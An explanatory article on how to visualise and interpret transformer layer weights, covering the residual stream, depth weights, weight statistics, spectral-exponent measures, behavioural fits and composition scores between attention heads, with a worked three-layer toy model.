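# Visualising layer weights and the influence between layers in transformer models

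## What is there to draw inside a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that takes text and predicts what comes next. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all build on it. Its core is a stack of layers, usually tens of them, which have largely the same structure but hold different numbers. Engineers choose the structure, but training sets the billions of numbers, so nobody knows in advance what a given layer of a new model will do. Visualisation is one way to find out. Researchers compute a quantity for each layer or pair of layers and draw it as a curve, a grid of coloured cells or a diagram of links.

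What such a drawing can show depends on which numbers a transformer contains and which further numbers it produces as it runs.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a paper about an interactive teaching tool, gives the example of "Data visualization empowers", which is split into the four tokens "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". An embedding matrix then supplies a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, each vector has 4,096 entries.

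From here on the layers only add to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At each token position it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. One rule therefore describes every layer:

**new state = old state + contribution**

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, define a layer's contribution as exactly this difference, the state after the layer minus the state before it. The contribution has two parts, because a layer consists of an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). If h is the state that enters the layer, the steps are:

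- a = Attention(Norm(h))
- m = MLP(Norm(h + a))
- new state = h + a + m

"Norm" stands for normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. The sublayer works on the rescaled copy, while the stream itself keeps its original size.

The attention sublayer is the only part of the layer that moves information between token positions. Its attention heads run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. For the current token, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token up to and including itself, and divides each result by the square root of the head's width. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The head multiplies each value vector by its share, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by a fourth matrix, the output matrix. Standard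 code joins the results of all heads end to end and does one large multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals running each head separately and adding the outputs, so a picture can show each head's contribution separately.

The MLP processes each position separately. In the plain version, one matrix expands the vector into a longer one, a non-linear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix brings the result back to the original width (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The entries just after the non-linear function are the "neurons". Llama models have a third matrix, which acts as a gate.

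After the last layer, the model normalises the state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This produces one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-2-7B. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Drawing the residual stream as a strip of 4,096 coloured cells per layer may show little more than an arbitrary choice of axes, because the individual entries need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, together with every matrix that connects to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Neurons are better suited to such a strip because, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which removes the freedom to rotate.

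### Three different things called "weights"

The word "weights" covers three kinds of number, and a heat map titled "layer weights" could show any of them.

*Parameter weights* are the entries of the matrices just described. Training fixes them, and they stay the same for every prompt. *Attention weights* are the softmax shares inside a head, which the model recomputes for every input.

*Depth weights* exist only in some architectures. An ordinary transformer adds up the embedding and all earlier contributions with a coefficient of 1 each, which leaves nothing to learn and not much to draw. *Attention Residuals* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, replaces this plain sum with a weighted one:

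input to sublayer l = α₀ × embedding + α₁ × output of sublayer 1 + … + αₗ₋₁ × output of sublayer l − 1

To compute the coefficients α, the model takes the dot product of the receiving sublayer's own learned vector with the normalised output of each earlier sublayer, then applies softmax, so the coefficients add up to 1. This resembles attention, but it weighs earlier outputs at the same token position instead of earlier tokens. These depth weights change with the input, so the Kimi Team had to average them over tokens before drawing them. *DenseFormer* (Pagliardini, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) describes an older design whose depth weights are ordinary parameters that stay fixed after training, so a single grid shows them exactly.

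The two designs also mix different things. DenseFormer averages whole states, each of which already includes what came before it, while *Attention Residuals* mixes separate contributions. The same ordinary transformer therefore produces a different grid under each definition. In DenseFormer's terms, it has a 1 for the latest state and a 0 for every earlier one, so its grid is a thin diagonal line. In the terms of *Attention Residuals*, it has a 1 for every earlier contribution, so its grid is a solid triangle. A reader who compared the two pictures without checking the definitions would conclude that they showed different models, one using only its most recent layer and the other using all layers equally.

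Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) presented as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, uses depth weights, as does the smaller *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). The block version of the method saves memory by grouping sublayers, adding up their outputs in the ordinary way within each group, and applying depth weights to the group totals. The Kimi Team found that about eight groups keep most of the benefit. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* contrasts this approach with DeepSeek V4, whose designers widened the residual path instead. In models like these, a layer no longer starts from the plain running total, so the simple update rule needs amending.

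Papers on depth weights also differ in what they count as a layer. *Attention Residuals* counts each attention or MLP sublayer as a layer, and in AliceAI's model a group of "eight layers" spans four full layers. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) avoids the confusion by using separate symbols, L for full layers and M = 2L for sublayers. An axis that runs to 32 may therefore belong to a model with 32 full layers or to one with 16.

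### Why every picture leaves most of it out

LLaMA-2-7B is small by current standards, but its 32 layers still contain far too much to look at. The model has 6,738,415,616 parameters, according to a table for a long-context variant in *Under the hood* (Yang, Stajer and Lukács, 2025). They are divided as follows.

| Part of the model | Matrices | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, one layer | 4 of 4,096 × 4,096 | 67,108,864 |
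| MLP, one layer | 3 of 4,096 × 11,008 | 135,266,304 |
| Normalisation, one layer | 2 lists of 4,096 | 8,192 |
| One layer in total | | 202,383,360 |
| All 32 layers | | 6,476,267,520 |
| Embedding, unembedding and final normalisation | 2 of 32,000 × 4,096, and 1 list of 4,096 | 262,148,096 |

A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels. At one pixel per parameter, a single layer would fill 24 such screens and the whole model more than 800. Running the model produces more numbers. Each token position passes through 33 states, the starting one and one after each layer, for a total of 135,168 numbers per token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives each attention head 500,500 attention weights. Depth weights, by contrast, are few enough to show in full in a small grid. By the formula of Pagliardini and colleagues, a DenseFormer with d layers has d(d + 3)/2 of them, or 560 for 32 layers.

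Drawing anything else requires choosing what information to discard. The usual first step is to summarise, for example by reducing a matrix of 16.8 million entries to its standard deviation, or a vector to its length. The next step is to scale the result. Csordás and colleagues, for instance, divide the length of a layer's contribution by the length of the state the layer received, because a contribution of length 5 is large beside a state of length 10 and negligible beside one of length 500. This ratio makes layers comparable but discards direction, so two layers with the same ratio may push the state in opposite ways.

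The last step maps the scaled number to something visible. Visualisation researchers call the shapes in a chart "marks" and the properties that carry the data "channels". *Channels and Substrates* (2026) gives the example of a bar chart, where the rectangles are the marks and their length is the channel. Pictures of transformers use position for curves across the layers, length for bars, colour for grids, width for ribbons between components, and links for diagrams of what feeds into what.

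Some of these channels are easier to read than others. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) describes experiments in which Cleveland and McGill asked people to judge values in different kinds of chart. Position along a common axis gave the most accurate judgements, followed by position along separate axes, then length, angle and area, with colour last. The paper calls for an end to studies of this type, though it acknowledges that others have replicated and extended the original work. Pictures of relations between layers almost have to use colour, because comparing 32 layers with 32 layers takes 1,024 cells, and each cell's position already identifies the pair. A reader can find the bright region of such a grid at a glance, but should not expect to tell 0.4 from 0.5.

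### Description, attribution and intervention

Two plots of a transformer's layers can look identical but rest on different evidence. The numbers may describe the model, attribute its output to its parts, or come from an intervention. Much of the disagreement about what such a plot means is about which kind of numbers it shows.

*Description* gives the value of a quantity, such as the spread of the entries in a matrix, the share of attention that one token gives another, or the similarity of two states. We can know such a value accurately without knowing whether the quantity affects the output.

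*Attribution* divides a result among the parts that produced it. The residual stream makes this unusually easy. Since the final state is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each MLP. Ferrando and colleagues write out this decomposition, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) identifies the additive structure as a key property that makes attribution possible. However, the final normalisation divides the state by a number that depends on all the contributions together, so the terms add up only if that number is held at its value from the run. A more basic limit is that the terms come from a run in which every layer was present. If one layer had added nothing, later layers would have received a different state and might have added something else.

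*Intervention* means changing part of the model and observing what follows. Csordás and colleagues skip a layer by setting the state after it equal to the state before it, then run the rest of the model and compare the outcome with the undisturbed run. This captures how later layers react, but only for the prompts tested and that way of removing a layer.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal, where a model declines a harmful request, to show what different kinds of evidence can support. If the activations at some layer (the numbers it produces during a run) predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can decode refusal from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, because earlier layers may encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. If the researcher replaces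 those activations and the refusal rate changes, that supports a causal claim under the tested conditions. It does not establish that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

Joshi and colleagues sort questions into associational, interventional and counterfactual, where counterfactual questions are about what would have happened on one particular input. Their scheme has no separate category for attribution. When attribution only divides up the numbers from an ordinary run, it is probably best treated as a refined description, even though words like "contribution" and "responsible" make it sound causal.

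### A model small enough to draw in full

All of this is easier to follow in a model small enough to write out in full. The example here is a transformer with one token, three layers and a residual stream of two coordinates. It leaves out normalisation, as Elhage and colleagues do in their toy models. Because there is only one token, its share of attention is 1. If the MLP also has no non-linear function, each layer reduces to one 2 × 2 matrix, and the layer's contribution is that matrix times the current state. Each column corresponds to a coordinate the layer takes in, and each row to a coordinate it adds to.

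The vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. The unembedding leaves the final state unchanged, so its first coordinate is the logit of A and its second is the logit of B. Unlike in a real model, the coordinates have a meaning from the start. The starting state is (1, 0).

| Layer | Matrix, top row / bottom row | What the layer adds | Contribution | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) / (2, 0) | (0, 2 × first coordinate) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
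| 2 | (0, 1) / (0, 0) | (second coordinate, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 2) |
| 3 | (0, 0) / (0, −0.5) | (0, −0.5 × second coordinate) | (0, −1) | (3, 1) |

The model ends with a logit of 3 for A and 1 for B, and it has twelve parameters, nine of which are zero.

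## What do the trained weights of each layer look like?

The worked model's matrices are small enough to fit in a table, which shows every weight. Real layers are far too large for that, so researchers use less detailed plots. Four kinds are common, and each is used to answer a different question.

A heat map draws each entry of a matrix as a cell coloured by value, usually with one hue for positive weights, another for negative ones and white for zero. It shows where the large weights are. For example, a strongly coloured column marks an input coordinate with a large effect on the output. Size is again a problem. A matrix from LLaMA-2-7B has more rows than a 4K screen has lines, so the plotting software has to merge neighbouring cells. If it averages them, positive and negative weights cancel and the colours fade towards white.

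A histogram counts how many weights take each value. It shows how large a typical weight is and whether a few are extreme, but not where each weight sits in the matrix. Shuffling the matrix's entries would therefore break the layer without changing its histogram.

Per-layer lines compare layers by plotting one number for each matrix, such as its mean, its standard deviation or a percentile, against depth. The mean is usually close to zero, so it isn't very informative. The standard deviation measures spread, but a few huge weights can raise it. Percentiles are less sensitive to these outliers. If the 25th percentile falls and the 75th rises, the middle half of the weights has spread out.

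The fourth kind of plot treats the matrix as an operation instead of a collection of numbers. A matrix stretches some input directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretch factors, sorted from largest to smallest. A curve of them shows whether a few directions dominate. The cumulative explained variance asks the same thing as a running share:

share explained by k dimensions = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²)

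If a matrix has singular values of 3 and 1, its first dimension explains 9/10 of the total. Principal component analysis, the usual way to get this curve, first subtracts each column's average. A curve that rises to 1 early means a few dimensions could approximate the whole matrix.

For the worked model, the summaries come out as follows. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

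| Layer | Mean | Standard deviation | Norm | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 2 | 2, 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | −0.125 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0 |

The standard deviation and the norm both halve at each layer, so a line plot of either shows a steep trend with depth. The explained-variance curves are also correct, but they are identical for all three layers because one dimension always accounts for all the variance.

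Plotting a matrix's singular values beside its heat map can show how many dimensions hold the visible structure, which the heat map alone does not show. *SLTrain* (2024), a paper on training with less memory, does this for attention output matrices in Llama-type models of 60 and 130 million parameters, before and after removing the strongest dimensions. The values that remain are small and spread fairly evenly over the matrix, so the visible structure was in the few dimensions removed.

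### What the PULI study found

Yang and colleagues applied the line plots and the explained-variance curves to PULI LlumiX 32K, a Hungarian language model built on a long-context variant of LLaMA-2-7B. In the MLP, the standard deviation of all three matrices (up, gate and down) rises towards the upper layers. The 25th percentile also falls and the 75th rises, so a few outliers don't explain the increase. In the attention sublayer, by contrast, the spread of the query, key, value and output weights shrinks with depth. The first and last layers are exceptions in both sublayers, and in the MLP they change much more than the layers between them.

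Most of the matrices need most of their dimensions to bring the explained variance close to 1, so reducing them would lose information. The main exceptions are the query and key matrices of the early layers, especially the first three, which need far fewer dimensions. The value and output matrices show the same pattern more weakly.

Yang and colleagues suggest, based on these trends, that layers have specific roles. That is a reasonable guess, but their static analysis does not test it, since they did not remove a layer or relate a weight pattern to the model's behaviour. They also did not draw the same plots for the base model, so the patterns cannot be attributed to Hungarian training. Other work makes it likely that most of them were already present in the Llama weights.

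The closest match to the PULI result is in *ARA* (2025), which compresses models by learning how many singular values can be removed from each matrix. In ordinary LLaMA-2-7B, without any Hungarian training like PULI's, the first three and last two layers kept relatively low ranks, and the query and key matrices compressed much further than the others. This is better evidence than the size of the singular values because it depends on what the model needs to keep working. The pattern doesn't hold for every transformer, however. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the first layer kept a larger rank than the second and third.

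There is also direct evidence that such curves survive further training. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) computed the standard deviation of the query, key, value and output matrices in every layer, then rescaled the curves to a common mean and spread to compare only their shapes. Llama-3.1-70B and a version that NVIDIA fine-tuned to follow instructions had virtually identical curves. By comparison, the curves of most pairs in a set of twelve models correlated at only 0.3 to 0.7.

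Fine-tuning for instructions is a milder change than teaching a model a new language, so models adapted to a new language are a better comparison for PULI. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models by how the shape of the singular-value spectrum varies from layer to layer. Two Chinese adaptations of LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.97 against the original, while six models not derived from it scored between 0.60 and 0.92. Part of the depth pattern may be common to many models. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that per-layer norms and a measure of effective rank follow similar trends across different pretrained models, with the effective rank of several components dropping in the last few layers. Plotting the difference between PULI's curves and those of its base model would show what the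 Hungarian text changed.

### Different weights, same model

A harder problem is that two sets of weights can look different but compute exactly the same function. This affects every plot so far, some more than others.

The order of the neurons in an MLP is arbitrary. Each neuron has a row in the up and gate matrices and a column in the down matrix, and reordering the neurons the same way in all three matrices leaves the output unchanged. This reordering can change a heat map beyond recognition, but it does not affect the histogram, standard deviation or singular values of each matrix. Apparent blocks or bands along the neuron axis of a heat map therefore mean nothing unless there is a reason for the order.

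The size of the weights is partly arbitrary too. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) gives the formula for the Llama 2 MLP, which in the names used here reads

m = (Swish(x · gate) × (x · up)) · down

where x is the normalised state, Swish is the non-linear function, and the multiplication sign joins the two vectors entry by entry. If one doubles the up matrix, every entry of x · up doubles. Halving the down matrix cancels this exactly. In a plot of standard deviations, the "up" line now jumps at that layer and the "down" line dips, while the model produces the same text as before. Doing this at every second layer would turn two smooth lines into zigzags. The gate matrix has no such freedom, because Swish does not simply double when its input does.

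In attention, queries and keys affect the output only through their product. The score between two tokens x and y is

score = (x · W_Q)(y · W_K)ᵀ = x · (W_Q W_Kᵀ) · yᵀ

apart from the division by a constant. One can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix and W_K by the matching inverse without changing the product. Llama models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, which rules out many of these changes, but doubling the queries and halving the keys still works. The value and output matrices of a head also matter only as a product.

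A plot of a layer's weights also depends on how the analyst processes them first. Llama's normalisation step includes a learned scaling vector, which *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* multiplies into the matrices that follow. The result is mathematically equivalent, but the plot will look different from one made without this step.

Doubling one matrix and halving its partner leaves the product of their spreads unchanged, so such rescaling could not have produced the PULI result, in which spread rises in both the up and down matrices and falls in both the queries and keys. The scaling vectors are a greater concern because, if they grow with depth, they could offset the shrinking query and key weights. Yang and colleagues do not report the size of these vectors.

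The simplest remedy is to plot the product. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (2024) does this for LLaMA-2-7B, showing the rank of the key-query product in each of the 32 layers. People who trace a model's ancestry have had to find remedies as well, because anyone passing off a copied model as new could rescale or reorder its weights as a disguise. *SELF* (2025) builds a fingerprint from query and key matrices in a form meant to withstand such changes, and *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes others that rest on products of attention matrices. (Products of matrices from different layers serve another purpose, finding out which layers are connected.)

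### Can the shape of a spectrum grade a layer?

Another way to avoid the problem of scale is to measure only the shape of the spectrum. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed the best-known measure of this kind, and the software tool WeightWatcher computes it for each layer. It starts from the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of the singular values of the weight matrix W. Plotted as a histogram with logarithmic axes, their upper tail often falls along a straight line in trained networks. The slope gives an exponent α:

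density of eigenvalues near λ ∝ λ^(−α)

Doubling λ makes eigenvalues eight times rarer when α = 3 but only four times rarer when α = 2, so a smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix, by contrast, stop at a fairly sharp edge. Martin and Mahoney interpret the heavy tail as evidence of correlations that training has built into the weights, and a smaller α as the sign of a better layer, down to a limit of 2. *SETOL* (2025) develops this into a theory and treats 2 as a critical value, below which it is much harder for a matrix to learn anything more.

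The estimate depends on where the tail begins. Zhang and colleagues always use the upper half of the eigenvalues and compute

α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ₀)

where the sum runs over the k eigenvalues in the tail and λ₀ is the largest one below it. For eigenvalues of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the tail is 4 and 8, λ₀ is 2, and α is 1 + 2/(ln 2 + ln 4), or about 1.96. Multiplying all four by 100 changes nothing, because only their ratios enter. Other studies search for the best starting point, and *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) shows that starting too high leaves too short a tail and inflates α.

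A typical plot shows α for each layer over a shaded "good" band, whose limits vary by source. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) gives the band as 2 to 6, with overfitting below and undertraining above. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) puts the upper limit at 4, so a layer at 5 counts as healthy in the first paper but nearly random in the second. Zhang and colleagues describe layers with a large exponent as relatively "over-trained", the reverse of the usual interpretation.

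Recent evidence is mixed on whether the exponent predicts anything. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (2026) set each layer's learning rate (the size of its training steps) from its exponent, and the resulting models predicted text better across several architectures and sizes. Zhang and colleagues predicted the benchmark scores of 499 models from their exponents alone, with an average error of about 2 points on the general-knowledge test MMLU. However, their method averages the scores of the three models with the most similar layer profiles, and the same profiles identified with 98% accuracy which of eight base models a derived model came from. The method may therefore succeed partly by matching related models, which tend to have similar scores, rather than by measuring quality from the weights.

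Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, including Mahoney, offer a statistical explanation for the link in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026). They use a measure related to α which, at its optimal setting, compares the ordinary average of the eigenvalues with their geometric average. Lower values should mean a better model. The rank correlation with accuracy was −0.66 across six Pythia models (a family of open research models) and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 in size to pass the usual 5% significance test, so these results are suggestive at best. The Pythia result also comes from the unembedding matrix, which belongs to no layer. The paper acknowledges that the measure did not work for vision transformers.

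Mason-Williams and colleagues dispute the link between the exponent and performance. They prove for a simple two-matrix network that rescaling can make norm-based measures arbitrarily high or low. Rescaling does not change the exponent, so they tested it by replacing one layer's trained matrix with random numbers. In GPT-2 and GPT-2-Large, two OpenAI models from 2019, this often had little effect on performance, even though most of the harmless replacements had exponents far outside the range considered good. Across all replacements, the correlation between the exponent and performance was close to zero (−0.04 and −0.13). They also generated 10,000 random 512 × 512 matrices, and about 17% had an exponent between 2 and 6 without any training.

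The experiment on Pythia-1B is less clear-cut than the paper's wording suggests. Replacing the query, key and value weights of one layer lowered accuracy from 47.7% to 41.6% on average, and replacing the first MLP matrix lowered it to 32.2%, so the modified models do not compute the same function as the original. One could also argue that the exponent was correct, because the replacement matrix was untrained and had the exponent of an untrained matrix. The experiment invalidates the inference from "this layer looks untrained" to "this model is worse", which a reader of the plot wants to make.

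The MLP formula shows that the exponent cannot measure what a layer computes. One can double one neuron's row in the up matrix, triple another's, and divide the matching columns of the down matrix by the same factors. The layer's output stays exactly the same, but the eigenvalues no longer change in proportion, so the exponent can change. Zhang and colleagues found their profiles stable under reordering and uniform rescaling, but that finding does not cover rescaling by different factors. The exponent may still follow training well, because in practice nobody rescales a trained model's neurons at random.

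*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) provides the clearest counterexample. It compared ordinary models with models that replace normalisation with a function that bounds activations. In the largest setting, 92.2% of the altered model's layers had an exponent below 6, against 63.6% of the ordinary model's, yet the altered model's loss on unseen text was 27.9% higher. An exponent plot is useful for spotting that a layer differs from its neighbours or that two models share an ancestor, but it is a poor way to judge the quality of layers.

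### From stored weights to what a layer does

No plot of a layer's weights alone can show how much the layer contributes, whatever statistic it uses, because the contribution also depends on the state that reaches the layer. In the worked model, the weight norms of layers 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 0.5, but from the usual start state (1, 0), layers 1 and 2 make contributions of equal length. If the model starts from (0, 1) instead, layer 1 adds nothing despite having the largest norm, because it responds only to the first coordinate, which is zero. Layer 2 then adds (1, 0) and layer 3 adds (0, −0.5), so the model ends at (1, 0.5).

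Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, therefore leave the stored matrices aside and estimate a matrix from each layer's behaviour. They run 2,000 passages of Wikipedia text through a model and collect the states before and after each layer, one row per token. After subtracting the averages, they compute the matrix T that best turns the first set of states into the second:

states after ≈ states before × T

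The fit minimises the total squared error. The singular values of T are then summarised in several ways, mainly by the effective rank, which here means the number of singular values above a small fraction of the largest.

Rescaling or reordering neurons cannot affect this result, because it does not change the states. The method also gives one matrix for a whole layer, whereas the stored weights of a real layer are seven matrices with non-linear steps between them. However, T describes the layer only on the text used for the fit. If every prompt gave the worked model a start state with a first coordinate of zero, the fit would show layer 1 doing nothing and could not recover the weight of 2.

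The result also depends on whether the fit includes the old state that the residual stream carries forward. Layer 1 of the worked model has singular values of 2 and 0, so it adds something in only one dimension. The map from the full state before the layer to the full state after it has singular values of about 2.41 and 0.41, which makes the layer appear to use two dimensions. Fu and colleagues take their states before the residual addition, so their numbers are not comparable with fits to the full stream.

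In GPT-2, whose states have 768 coordinates, the effective rank is 683, 740 and 728 in the first three layers. It drops to 323 in the fourth and then climbs steadily to 756 in the last. Fu and colleagues interpret this as compression followed by expansion, and report a similar cycle, often milder, in one Llama and one DeepSeek model. RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions instead of predicting the next word, keeps a high rank throughout.

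The drop in effective rank is less certain than it looks from a single curve. The fourth layer's effective rank ranges from 64 to 507 depending on the threshold, while the ranks of the first two layers barely change. When Fu and colleagues repeat the analysis after passing the states through non-linear functions, the rank stays high at every depth, so the compression may be partly an artefact of the linear fit. The fit also worsens with depth, missing about 11% of the output in the first layer and 38% in the last, if the printed values are percentages, as the definition seems to require. Attention is probably one cause, because T is applied to each token separately and so can't easily capture what a layer brings in from other tokens.

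The labels beside the layers in the GPT-2 table, such as "Syntax Analysis" and "Semantic Core", come from earlier studies, not from the spectra. The table also lists negative values for the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that should lie between 0 and 1. The formula requires the singular values in ascending order, but the paper sorts them in descending order, which would flip the sign. If this is the cause, the fourth layer has the highest coefficient of the twelve, at 0.61, and the last layer has the lowest, at 0.19.

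## Can weights show which layers are connected?

An ordinary transformer adds up all earlier contributions with a weight of 1 each, so the sum cannot show whether layer 20 depends more on layer 3 than on layer 7, but the matrices of those layers might. A layer responds to some directions of the residual stream and not to others, so an earlier layer has little direct influence on it unless the earlier layer's contribution lies along the directions it responds to. Researchers say that the earlier layer "writes to" the stream and the later layer "reads from" it. They measure the overlap between the directions written and the directions read by multiplying the two layers' matrices.

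### Virtual weights

Suppose an earlier layer ends with a matrix W_out, which turns some internal vector u into the contribution W_out u. A later layer begins by multiplying the state by a matrix W_in. Leaving normalisation aside, the state is a sum, so the multiplication splits into one term per source:

W_in × state = W_in × embedding + … + (W_in W_out) × u + …

The product W_in W_out links the inside of the earlier layer to the inside of the later one, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call its entries virtual weights because the model never stores them. There are far too many to draw. In LLaMA-2-7B, multiplying the up matrix of a later MLP by the down matrix of an earlier one gives 11,008 × 11,008 virtual weights, about 121 million, and the model's 32 layers form 496 such pairs.

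The usual summary is the composition score, which reduces each product to one number:

composition score = ‖W_in W_out‖ / (‖W_in‖ × ‖W_out‖)

The vertical bars stand for the norm. The norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Doubling either matrix doesn't change the score, which removes one of the problems with plots of weight size.

In the worked model each layer has a single matrix that both reads and writes, so the scores take little work.

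| Layers | Later matrix × earlier matrix, top row / bottom row | Norm of the product | Product of the norms | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | (2, 0) / (0, 0) | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 |
| 1 → 3 | (0, 0) / (−1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 → 3 | (0, 0) / (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0 |

Layer 1 writes to the second coordinate, which layers 2 and 3 both read. Layer 2 writes to the first coordinate, which layer 3 does not read. A grid with earlier layers as columns and later layers as rows would have two filled cells and one empty cell. A link diagram would have two arrows out of layer 1 and none out of layer 2.

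Scores need a baseline, because even unrelated matrices overlap a little. If one matrix points in random directions, the squared score averages 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates in the stream. With two coordinates, a typical chance score is about 0.71, so the 1s in the table are weaker evidence of a connection than they appear. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates, a typical chance score is about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes before drawing their links. Most of the attention heads they examined composed much less than random matrices would.

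Even a score well above chance shows only that a connection is possible. Layer 1 of the worked model adds nothing when the model starts from (0, 1), yet both of its scores are 1. A score of 0 does not rule out all influence in a real model either. Normalisation divides the whole state by its size, so a large contribution in directions that a later layer does not read still shrinks the part that it does. An earlier layer can also act through a third layer in between, which a score for two matrices does not measure.

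### Queries, keys and values

Researchers have mostly applied the score to attention heads, where the steps from one head to the next are close to linear. A head reads the residual stream through its query, key and value matrices, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways. In query composition, the earlier head's output changes the later head's query at the current token. In key composition, it changes the keys of the tokens that the later head might attend to. Both change where the later head attends. Value composition instead changes the information that the later head moves, so information passes through the two heads in sequence.

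Elhage and colleagues compute the score from the products W_QK (query and key) and W_OV (value and output), since only these products affect what a head does:

key composition = ‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)

W_QK belongs to the later head and W_OV to the earlier one. The query version transposes W_QK, and the value version replaces W_QK with the later head's W_OV.

The standard example of key composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. If a prompt contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace" next.

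1. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token. At "Lovelace", it adds information about "Ada".
2. The induction head, in the second layer, computes its key at "Lovelace" partly from that information, so the key now stands for "comes after Ada".
3. At the second "Ada", the induction head's query matches this key. The head attends to "Lovelace" and raises its logit.

An induction head needs an earlier layer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains that a head computes its attention score from only two tokens, so the score cannot depend on the token before the one it attends to unless an earlier head has copied that information to the attended token's position. A composition plot should therefore show a strong link from the previous-token head to the keys of each induction head.

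Elhage and colleagues found such links in a two-layer model without MLPs. Almost nothing else stood out in their original diagram, partly because of a software bug. Their code had reordered the matrices in each product to save time. This preserves some quantities, such as eigenvalues, but changes the norm. In the worked model, multiplying in the reverse order would give a score of 0 for layers 1 → 3 and 1 for layers 2 → 3, the opposite of the correct scores. The corrected diagram keeps the main link and adds others. For example, two of the induction heads also draw on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

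### Do the scores predict what heads do?

In very small models, weights roughly show which layers are connected. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a two-layer model with eight heads per layer to pick the right label from a short list of examples. To map the connections by experiment, it switched off all but one head in each layer and measured the accuracy of every pair. It also kept the second layer's value vectors from the full model, so the first-layer head could help only by changing the second layer's attention. Copying a random label from the prompt gives 50% accuracy. The best pair, head 2 in the first layer and head 3 in the second, reached 90%.

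The composition scores for the same model, drawn as a heat map coloured by distance from the average, recovered the main links. Head 2 stood out for keys and head 6 for values, as in the experiments. But the map was much noisier, and someone without the experimental grid beside it would have had trouble choosing which cells to believe. (The experiments had a trap of their own. Removing first-layer heads one at a time made only head 2 look important, because heads 1 and 5 do similar work and could cover for each other.)

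The plain score does worse in a larger model. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested it on GPT-2 small, using a group of heads that other researchers had traced by intervention. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice, inhibition heads pass this on, and a mover head then attends less to "John" and copies "Mary". The pairs of heads known to be connected did not reliably score higher than randomly chosen heads.

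The size of the matrices may explain this. Each head in GPT-2 small uses 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. If two heads stretch all their 64 directions equally and share only one direction, the norm of the product is 1 and the product of the norms is 64, so the score is about 0.016. The shared direction is a perfect channel between the heads, but the score is less than half of what two unrelated heads get by chance. Even if all 64 directions matched, the score would be only 0.125.

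Merullo and colleagues therefore split the earlier head's matrix into its 64 singular components, each of which writes along a single direction, and scored them separately. This worked much better. For one inhibition head, a single component's score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average for the inhibition head's components. They then deleted the top-scoring component from each inhibition head and measured how much more the mover head attended to "Mary" than to the first "John". The difference usually fell by 7–14%, although the edit to one of the four heads had little effect by itself.

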